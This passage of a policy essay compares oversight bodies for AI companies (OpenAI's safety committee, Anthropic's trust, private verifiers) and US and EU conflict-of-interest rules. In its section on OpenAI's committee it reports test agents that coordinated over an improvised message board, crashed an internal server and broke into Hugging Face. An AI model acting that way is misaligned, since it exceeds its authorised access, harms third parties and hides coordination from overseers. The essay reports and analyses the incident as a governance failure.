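- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want the body to control its own membership and to judge the company by standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Meta's Oversight Board uses international human rights law. For an AI company, the standards could come from its own published commitments, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. But Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Oversight Board, has objected that this constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

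Much of the design of Meta's Oversight Board would work at an AI company, especially the secure funding and the protection against dismissal. It is less clear that a body modeled on a court would suit decisions about releasing dangerous models. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but nobody can recall a model once its files are public. An AI board would therefore often have to decide before the release, based on a forecast. If the evidence described a weakness that attackers could use, the board could not publish its full reasons, but it could still publish the result and the vote.

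Yoshino and Lemos also want the overseers to be independent and representative. They use "representative" mainly to mean drawn from a range of countries and cultures, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation. Their list has no seats for users, workers or competitors, so they are proposing an impartial board with a global membership.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began with very little independence. In May 2024, the company announced that four directors would lead it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

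Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body. According to The Decoder, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee's present powers rest on agreements from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change, and they set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the foundation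 and gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum also requires the company's directors, when deciding safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is an unusual way to deal with a conflict of interest, because it forbids directors to act on the conflict without removing it. A director who voted to release a risky model for the money could claim that the mission required it, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

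Rules on the members' own finances would be easier to check, but the memorandum has none specific to the committee. It requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without describing them, and does not mention what committee members earn or whether they may own shares in OpenAI. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

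The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, values at close to $200 billion. The foundation's grants to charity depend largely on that money. The committee is part of the foundation, so it has a conflict of interest even if no member owns shares, because delaying an important model may reduce the foundation's value.

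#### Overlapping boards

Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, although he can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors get. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least one other foundation director to be off the company's board within a year. Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named one. Everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI had recently added to both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

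A person on both boards has to decide, as a foundation director, whether to stop plans that she may have approved as a company director. The California agreement requires such people to attend annual training on their duties to each board, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Explaining these duties cannot make a director sceptical of a plan she recently supported.

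In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is also a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government's testing office. The foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

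The recusal extends beyond OpenAI's own models, with good reason, because a harsh finding about a competitor could also help OpenAI. But it also prevents the government's testing office from using one of its best-known experts for its main work. The announcement does not mention whether Christiano still holds any shares from his time at the company.

However, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen him. But he has only one vote, and appointing a critic can make a committee look more independent than it is.

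#### The committee's record in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. It had also asked for more information many other times, which sometimes delayed a release too. He said that nobody had pushed back.

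Kolter's account suggests the committee does more than approve what the company sends it. But OpenAI has not published which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. Readers can make that kind of judgment about Meta because the Oversight Board publishes its decisions.

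The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board during testing since May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the traffic in May. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

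When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on July 21, it said the committee would oversee the review. The company has not disclosed whether it had told the committee about the earlier problems. Either staff failed to report them to the members, or the members knew about them and accepted the risk or failed to see it.

The case also shows a limit of the power to stop a release. The agents did the damage during testing, when OpenAI had not yet released the models involved. The committee's remit includes model development, and its right of approval extends to any company action on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, so outsiders don't know whether the decision to resume testing on July 7 needed the committee's approval.

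Even with full authority, the committee's members would have struggled to follow events that changed daily. They all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. For ordinary releases, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The committee has to rely largely on what these people tell it.

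The committee may also hear less from employees than it used to. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from their safety jobs in 2026, they addressed the committee directly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but employees' caution would hurt a committee with no known staff more than most.

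### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a clear rule against financial conflicts for its trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, whose backgrounds include AI safety, national security and public policy. Later appointments have included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. The rule is stricter than the test for the EU's panel of experts, which doesn't clearly exclude shareholders.

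Anthropic has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The trustees choose their own successors but consult the company first, and the founders helped select the original trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of five individuals. Frazier thinks the founders' role in the selection could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

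The trustees also serve one-year terms. A trustee who wants to stay may not want to fall out with the colleagues who choose new trustees, or with the company those colleagues consult. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the short terms and the secrecy of the agreement that governs the trust.

#### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors but carries no right to profits. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the number of directors the trust could elect would rise over time. The trust can now choose four of the seven directors. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

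The trust therefore appoints directors and acts as a safety board only indirectly. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against the release, then replace a majority of the directors if the board did not listen. They could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's 2026 securities filing. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing also rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy.

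Replacing directors is a drastic and slow way to stop one release, but the threat of removal could still give directors a reason to listen to the trustees. The trust may also have quicker methods. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that the board has the final say on releasing a model.

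The rule against financial stakes applies to Anthropic's trustees, but the directors they choose must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public mission and the interests of the people its work affects, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They may therefore consider how much revenue a delay would cost. OpenAI's directors may not consider lost revenue on questions of safety, though nearly all the people at the foundation who oversee them also sit on the company's board.

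#### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds that the first left control with the trust, while a later one added a special share to give the founders this majority. If the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the other shareholders.

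The founders cannot use that share to elect the trust's four directors, but shareholders have a way to change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes earlier descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers saying that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The critique objects that the public did not know how large that majority had to be. After reading the 2026 filing, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

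There is a reasonable case for giving shareholders some power of this kind. Nobody elects the trustees, who largely choose their own successors, and without this power shareholders would have no remedy if the trustees acted foolishly or dishonestly. The lawyers who described the original design called the power a failsafe. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties.

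Still, shareholders' power to overrule the trust weakens the protection that the trustees' lack of a financial stake is supposed to give. The trust matters most when safety would cost the company a great deal of money, which is also when shareholders have most reason to overrule it. Founders and employees may care about the mission too, and many joined because of it, but the design then relies on their good intentions, as an ordinary company would. Without the full agreement, outsiders also can't judge how easily the trustees could resist, or whether a threat to overrule them has ever influenced a decision.

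### Private verifiers

Some lawmakers want to move safety checks from the companies' own boards to outside firms. Under these proposals, the government would set the safety results it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would know the technology better, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

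A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026 as the successor to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A Californian bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards, but it failed in 2026.

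LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards as easily as raise them. This conflict would be more direct than most of those on company boards, because a verifier might have to win a developer's business again each year, while Kolter's committee does not have to do so with OpenAI.

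As an alternative, LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer also wants customers, but it loses its own money if it underestimates a risk and has to pay for the damage. Its incentive to judge risks accurately is strongest for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough for it to cover. The incentive would be weaker for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer, because the public would bear the losses the insurer couldn't pay.

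Supporters of private verifiers can reply that the licence is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. In Hadfield's version, the government holds the verifiers accountable for safety standards, and a verifier that risks losing its licence has a reason not to be too lenient with its customers. This works only if officials can identify lenient verifiers before a disaster happens. Doing so takes some of the expertise that the government is assumed to lack, though checking a sample of audits is easier than auditing every model. A law could also have developers pay the fee but let officials assign the verifier, so that strict verifiers would not lose business to lenient ones.

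## What do the rules on conflicts of interest and balance require?

A government that licensed private verifiers would have to decide which of their ties to AI developers were acceptable. Rules for advisory boards already address this problem through conflict-of-interest rules, which cover each member's own ties, and balance rules, which cover the mix of members.

### From declaring an interest to leaving the board

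The mildest tool is a declaration of interests. It informs officials of ties they might otherwise miss, but it doesn't remove those ties, and it depends on the member's honesty and the form's design. In 2008, outside advisers to the US government listed the sources of their income and assets on a disclosure form, but not the value, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Nazzaro, 2008), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government. Officials had to ask to find out whether an adviser held $500 or $5 million of shares.

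Publishing a declaration of interests lets other people check it. Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle these declarations. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

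Disclosure before a meeting gives critics time to object while officials can still replace a member, though it is less useful if the panel's topics change after work begins. Experts may disclose more to a confidential committee than to the public, but outsiders then have to trust the committee. None of these systems stops members from acting on their interests, and in some experiments disclosure made advisers more biased.

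Recusal keeps a member out of one decision and lets her work on the rest. Under US ethics regulations, in a 2009 edition on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, a member recuses herself by not taking part and usually doesn't have to put it in writing, so outsiders may never find out. Recusal also works badly when a conflict affects most of a board's work, as with Paul Christiano at CAISI. And it cannot stop colleagues from going easy on a company because they like the member who used to work there.

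Divestment means selling the shares or giving up whatever else causes the conflict. Under the US regulations, a sale ends the disqualification, and an agency can order a sale if the conflict is substantial. A member who divests no longer gains from a favourable decision, but she may still have friends at the company and hope to work there. White House officials reportedly remained worried about Collin Burns after he gave up his equity. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell.

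A waiver relaxes the rules for someone the board needs. To grant one to an adviser on a US federal committee, the official responsible for appointing her must certify in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The official can consider how unusual her qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a similar expert without the conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of the waiver. A waiver lets the board keep a scarce expert, but it does not remove the conflict, and the official who grants the waiver may have wanted her on the board from the start.

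An exclusion rule keeps a whole class of people off a board. In 2010 President Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees, in a memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. Officials can enforce such a ban by checking a register. But it applies equally to lobbyists for a cancer charity and a tobacco company, and it doesn't cover an executive who makes the tobacco company's case without registering.

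A cooling-off period is a temporary restriction before or after a member's service. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2026) tells advisers to stay out of a case involving someone who employed them within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. By that measure, Miles Brundage's job at OpenAI, which ended in 2024, would no longer have counted when he joined the EU's panel in 2026. Former advisers may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. Cooling-off periods give loyalties time to fade and make it harder to sell inside knowledge. But a year may be too short for someone who spent ten years at a company, and if she still owns shares in it, waiting does not reduce her financial interest.

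### What "fairly balanced" means in US law

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it thought special interests had too much influence over federal agencies. The Act covers most outside groups that advise the US government, but not committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. It also calls for provisions to ensure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. Congress must follow these guidelines when it creates a committee by law, and presidents and agency heads must follow them, where they apply, when they create their own.

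The reference to functions suggests that the right mix of members depends on the committee's job. A committee that checks whether a test measures a model's ability to write malicious code may need little besides different kinds of technical expertise. If the same committee had to advise on how much risk the public should accept, it would be hard to call it balanced if its members were all security engineers.

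The ban on inappropriate influence covers problems that the balance requirement does not. For example, an agency could appoint equal numbers of supporters and critics of AI companies, then press them all to soften their report. But the Act doesn't define inappropriate influence, and it doesn't list the viewpoints that a committee needs or set numbers for each.

An agency that sets up a committee on its own initiative must submit a plan for balancing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains. Courts have mostly left agencies free to decide what balance means. In March 2026, however, a federal judge found that the government's replacement of an entire vaccine committee was probably unlawful (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

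A plan is of little use if the agency doesn't know what its candidates think. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined nine departments and agencies that relied heavily on scientific advice and found that only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently collected enough information to judge its expert members' points of view and used it to balance its committees. The others' committees may have been balanced anyway, but the agencies would have had difficulty proving it.

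### Experts as temporary government employees

An expert who joins a US advisory committee to give her own judgment usually becomes a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 to make it easier to hire outsiders for occasional work. The agency expects her to serve no more than 130 days a year. Ethics rules apply to her even if she is unpaid, including on days when she does no government work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, requires her to file a financial report and attend live ethics training before she can take part in the committee's deliberations.

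A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), also forbids her to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law applies even to members of a committee with no binding powers. She must also count the interests of her spouse, her minor children, her business partners, her employer and anyone with whom she is discussing a job.

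Prosecutors seldom use the law. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal prosecutions, had counted two under this section of the U.S. Code by August of the 2026 fiscal year. The number could be low because people obey the law, or because officials settle problems informally or miss them.

The law applies only if the committee's work would have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. A "particular matter" must also focus on specific people or companies or on an identifiable class, such as an industry. A review of one company's model would qualify, as would a safety standard for all AI developers. Advice on how the whole country should prepare for AI might be too broad to qualify, in which case members could give it regardless of how many AI shares they owned.

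Members of advisory committees have a large exemption for conflicts of interest that arise from their jobs. The regulations give the example of a chemist who works for a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine. He may help write standards for trials of all AIDS vaccines, because the standards affect his employer only as one of a group. By the same reasoning, an AI company's employee could help write a safety standard for the whole industry. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer, however, and according to the Commerce Department it does not cover contractors either. A consultant with one small contract could therefore face a stricter rule than a full-time employee of the same company.

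The exemption also doesn't apply if a rule has a "special or distinct effect" on the member's employer. This could matter a great deal for AI, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. The regulations include an example for a similar exemption, which covers university staff on leave. In it, a grant programme is open to every university but only two or three could realistically win, so the effect on those universities is distinct. An ethics official might well reach the same conclusion about a standard that in practice applied to three AI companies, and bar their employees from working on it.

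### How a label can remove the rules

A representative member is not a government employee, so 18 U.S.C. 208 does not apply to her. The Commerce Department says representatives are not subject to any ethics rules, although it expects them not to misuse government resources, confidential information or their position. This exemption makes sense for a trade union's spokesperson, but it also lets an agency avoid checking an expert for conflicts by calling her a representative.

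GAO found that three of the nine agencies it examined, the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, appointed all or nearly all their advisers as representatives, including people whose job was to give independent scientific advice. Under its charter, Agriculture's committee on microbes in food was supposed to be impartial, yet every member was officially a representative. The three departments had 30 other scientific and technical committees, with about 750 members. The Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the health department appointed experts to similar committees as special government employees and did check them for conflicts.

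GAO's report shows that nobody looked for conflicts, but GAO did not investigate whether any member had one, so the report does not show that conflicts distorted the advice. Officials at the three departments described the practice as a long-standing custom. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics, however, was concerned that some agencies might be using the label mainly to spare members from financial disclosure, and it wrote that any such appointments were improper and should be corrected immediately.

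The ethics office also clarified in guidance that an agency should not appoint someone as a representative merely because she is an expert in a field such as biology. She has to speak for a group with a stake in the matter. The word "representative" in a committee's founding document does not determine a member's status either, because it may only mean that the membership should be varied.

GAO checked again in 2008 and found that the guidance had only partly worked. One of the three departments still appointed mainly representatives to its scientific committees, and another still had a majority of representatives. The third had largely stopped appointing them, but then created two new committees with questionable appointments. One department recorded every member of some committees as representing the committee itself. The official in charge of the government's guidance on committees told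 GAO that he could only suggest changes, and that some agencies might not feel bound by the guidance because "it is not in the law."

GAO had also recommended asking genuine representatives whether they stood to gain personally from the committee's work, for example through shares or patents. The ethics office replied that it had no authority over people who were not government employees. A union's economist could therefore own shares in an AI company without the government or her union knowing.

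Vague wording still causes confusion about members' status. The order that set up the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Federal Register, 2025) calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors" outside government. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Under the ethics office's guidance, the order's wording does not make them representatives, and their status depends on whether the president wants their own judgment or their industries' views.

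### How the European Commission labels its experts

The European Commission's general rules for expert groups, which date from 2016, make a member's role more explicit. They sort members into five types:

- Type A members are individuals who serve in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest.
- Type B members are individuals who represent an interest that several organisations share, such as that of consumers or small firms.
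- Type C members are organisations, including companies, trade unions, charities and universities, which choose the people who attend.
- Type D members are the authorities of EU countries.
- Type E members are other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations.

Type A members have to declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations in a register. Members of Types B and C don't have to make the same personal declaration, but they have to join the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission also has to aim for a balanced mix of members, though the rules give no formula for one.

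A professor who advised the Commission on AI could be a Type A member herself or represent her university, which would be the Type C member. She would have the same knowledge and shares either way, but she would have to declare the shares only as a Type A member. The Commission could therefore avoid a declaration by inviting the university instead of the professor, much as the American departments avoided one by calling experts representatives. But the register shows each member's type, so an outsider can at least see which the Commission chose.

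### ANSI's one-third rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits the organisations that write many US technical standards, defines balance by the share of committee members from each interest category. No single category should have more than a third of the members on a committee that writes a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. The categories usually include at least producers, users and people with a general interest, such as academics.

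On a 12-member committee writing a safety standard for AI agents, producers could therefore have four seats. They would need the votes of three other members to win a majority. If a committee goes over the limit, the organisation that runs it has to look for members from other categories, but the committee's work isn't automatically blocked. ANSI can also approve a different test of balance.

Anyone with a list of members and their categories can check the arithmetic, a clear advantage over "fairly balanced". But the result depends on who assigns the categories. The organisation that runs the committee defines them, and members usually propose which one they belong in, subject to the organisation's approval. The choice can be difficult in AI. Microsoft, for example, sells its own AI products and also uses OpenAI's models. If the committee already had four producers and Microsoft joined as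 a user, members with a stake in selling AI would hold five of the 12 seats without breaking the rule.

ANSI's test also counts members by type of organisation, regardless of their opinions or personal finances. Four academics who have spent their careers criticising AI companies would count the same way as four who have defended them.

### One researcher under different rules

Suppose a professor left an AI company three years ago but kept $20,000 in vested shares. A charitable foundation pays her university for her research on AI safety. Whether she can serve on a committee as a special government employee depends on the committee's task and whether the company's shares trade publicly.

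If they do, she could not help review the company's own model without a waiver, because the exemption for cases that directly involve a company covers only up to $15,000 of shares. She could help review a competitor's model, even if a harsh verdict would benefit her old company. The limit is $25,000 when a case affects a company but doesn't directly involve it, and the regulations allow an adviser with $20,000 of shares in the maker of a lung cancer drug to review the only competing drug. She could also help write a standard for the whole industry, because the limit for shares in a single company is also $25,000 there. Shares that her husband or young children owned would count towards all these limits.

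If the company were private, none of these exemptions would apply. She would need a waiver for any of the three tasks that directly and predictably affected the company, even if her shares were worth only $500.

The grant would cause fewer problems than the shares. The regulations give the example of a professor who reviews a heart device from a company that also pays her university to help develop a dialysis machine. She may take part as long as the committee's decision would not affect the dialysis contract. The AI professor's grant comes from a foundation with no case before the committee, so it would probably not stop her from reviewing a model. Foundations might spend more on her field if the committee found the model dangerous, but that effect is too uncertain to count as direct and predictable. Under the US rules, her $20,000 of shares would therefore matter a great deal and the grant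 hardly at all, although her laboratory may depend on the grant.

Other boards would treat the same shares differently. The table covers a case in which the company's shares trade publicly and its new model is up for review.

| Her position | Could she review the company's model? | Who would learn about her shares? |
|---|---|---|
| US special government employee | Only with a waiver | Ethics officials, and anyone who asked for a copy of the waiver |
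| US representative member | Yes | Possibly nobody |
| Member of a National Academies committee | Only if the Academies could find no suitable expert without a conflict | The Academies, and the public if they made an exception |
| Member of the EU's Scientific Panel | Perhaps, since Regulation 2025/454 does not clearly rule out shareholders, but officials could give the task to someone else | The public, if officials judged that the shares had to be declared |

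In the second case, an agency could not properly appoint her as a representative just because she understands AI. It would have to find a group for her to represent, such as an association of university researchers, and then her shares would no longer matter under the ethics rules.

On an ANSI committee writing a safety standard, she would probably belong to the general interest category because she works for a university. Her seat would then count towards balancing the producers, including the company whose shares she owns.

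## In theory, when do opposing advocates beat neutral judges?

ANSI's one-third limit keeps any single interest from controlling a committee, but a committee with no interested members wouldn't need the limit. Economists have offered two reasons to include interested members. People with opposing stakes may reveal evidence that the other side would rather hide, and they may search for evidence harder than a neutral person would. Some of the assumptions behind these arguments fit AI badly.

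### Evidence that one side would rather hide

Suppose a developer has tested a new model and knows whether its risk is low, moderate, high or extreme. It can show a board the results or withhold them, but it cannot forge them. A developer with a low-risk model will show the results, so the board can infer that a silent developer's model poses at least a moderate risk. A developer with a moderate-risk model will then disclose too, so that the board doesn't suspect anything worse, and a developer with a high-risk model will do the same for the same reason. Only a developer with an extreme-risk model has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the board can infer extreme risk from silence.

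Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a decision-maker can depend on evidence from people with a stake in the result. If she is sceptical enough to reason as this board does, and knows which facts matter and what each party wants, she may not need competing parties. If she lacks that knowledge or scepticism, competition alone is generally not enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which Gentzkow and Kamenica define as at least one party wanting the truth known, whatever it is.

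If an AI model is dangerous, safety campaigners and perhaps a competitor will usually want the board to find out, but they can't reveal test results that only the developer has. Scepticism has a similar limit, because the board can treat a developer's silence as suspicious only if it knows that the evidence exists, and the developer can say that it never ran the test. OpenAI's safety committee would have had a similar problem before the break-in at Hugging Face if nobody had told it about the earlier warning signs.

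A board can learn more from a side's failure to produce evidence if it knows which side is likely to have it. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an adversarial procedure, in which two parties argue before an impartial arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Although he assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, he found the adversarial procedure strictly better, because it lets the arbitrator decide who bears the burden of proof and so learn something from a contest that neither party clearly wins.

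A small example shows how this can work. Half of all models are safe. A developer can prove the truth about its model with probability 0.9 and its critics can do so with probability 0.3, but neither will volunteer evidence against its own side. Suppose that neither produces any proof. If the model is safe, this happens with probability 0.1, the chance that the developer has no proof. If the model is dangerous, it happens with probability 0.7, the chance that the critics have none. The probability that the model is dangerous is therefore

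0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

The board should block the model unless the developer proves it safe. It will then err only by blocking safe models whose developers could not prove their safety, which happens in 5 per cent of all cases. If an arbitrator investigates alone and finds proof with probability 0.6, the average of the two parties' chances, they have to guess in the other 40 per cent of cases. Half the guesses will be wrong, so the error rate is 20 per cent.

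The working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not. In the example, a developer that always had proof would eliminate the remaining errors. Raising the critics' chance of having proof from 0.3 to 0.4 would change nothing, and the board would do equally well if no critics took part.

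This is surprisingly good news for an AI board, because the developer's superior knowledge becomes a reason to demand proof from the developer. Requiring proof would also protect people who are not represented. But tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. If developers could prove safety for only three safe models in ten, this rule would block the other seven. The board would then have to accept weaker evidence and again judge how much to trust it.

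Adding parties doesn't always produce more evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose more. For example, a small safety group and a larger one might each leave an expensive report on a model's flaws to the other. An additional party can then make the decision-maker worse off. When hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, each party may disclose more if it expects the others to disclose more. A board of opposing parties would therefore work better with penalties for concealing test results than with a procedure that makes submissions expensive.

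### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models an earlier stage, when somebody still has to find the evidence. A decision-maker can choose one of two opposing causes or a status quo between them. For an AI board, the causes might be full release and a ban, and the status quo a limited trial. She chooses a cause if investigators find evidence for it alone, and keeps the status quo if they find evidence for both causes or for neither. She cannot observe the investigators' effort and can reward them only according to the final decision.

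Suppose that searching for evidence on one side costs $10,000 and succeeds with probability 0.3. A single neutral investigator's bonus has to depend on the decision departing from the status quo, because a bonus for keeping the status quo would reward her for doing nothing. If she searches on one side, she earns the bonus with probability 0.3. If she searches on both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 to her chances, so the bonus has to be about $83,000 to make that search worth its cost, and her expected pay is $35,000.

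Suppose instead that two advocates each search on one side and earn a bonus if their own cause wins. Each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a bonus of about $48,000 covers the cost of the search. Their expected pay is $10,000 each, or $20,000 together, for the same two searches. If a search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both, because the second search would not raise her chance of earning it and might lower it. She would also have a reason to hide evidence, because if she found some on both sides, she could still earn the bonus by reporting only one side's.

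Few boards pay members by result, but some representative members have a stake in the result anyway. A company's representative works for an employer that profits from a release, and a campaigner's organisation may attract donations if it stops one. An impartial expert on a fixed fee doesn't have the conflicting incentives of the investigator in the model. She may work hard out of conscience or for her reputation, but she gains nothing else from extra work.

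Advocates may have an advantage even when their pay doesn't depend on the result. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that can reward the information itself, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when the partisans argue opposite sides.

However, advocates also select what they present. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assumed that each party produces the evidence most favourable to itself, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample, and found that neither system is always better. If five tests gave danger scores of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 9, the developer would present the 2 and its opponent the 9. A board that took the midpoint would arrive at 5.5, while a neutral investigator who averaged all five would arrive at 4. The average is probably the better guide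 to ordinary product faults, but for a rare catastrophe the 9 may matter most, and an opponent would make sure the board noticed it.

The two sides also have very different budgets. In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, the advocates face the same search costs, but a developer can have hundreds of staff with internal access test its model, while a civil society group may have to test the public version after release. A board that wanted the benefits the theory predicts would have to pay for the poorer side's research and give that side access to the unreleased model.

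### Advice that nobody can check

Much of what a board hears is opinion, such as a forecast of how many people will misuse a model. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied experts who know the truth but cannot prove it. A decision-maker consults them one after the other, and each expert wants a decision somewhat different from the one that would be best for the decision-maker.

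Suppose a board must choose how long to delay a release for further tests. An industry adviser wants a delay one month shorter than the ideal, so the board cannot take her figure literally. A second industry adviser with the same bias has no reason to correct her. In the model, consulting a second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even with opposed experts, a single round of advice cannot reveal the whole truth, though a longer debate that allows rebuttal may.

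By this reasoning, whether board members disagree matters more than how many there are. If five AI companies all want weaker rules for the industry, the board would learn little by hearing from all of them. When the board reviews one company's model, a competitor may well want a longer delay, but out of bias against the developer rather than concern for the public interest. People suspected Amazon of this bias in June 2026.

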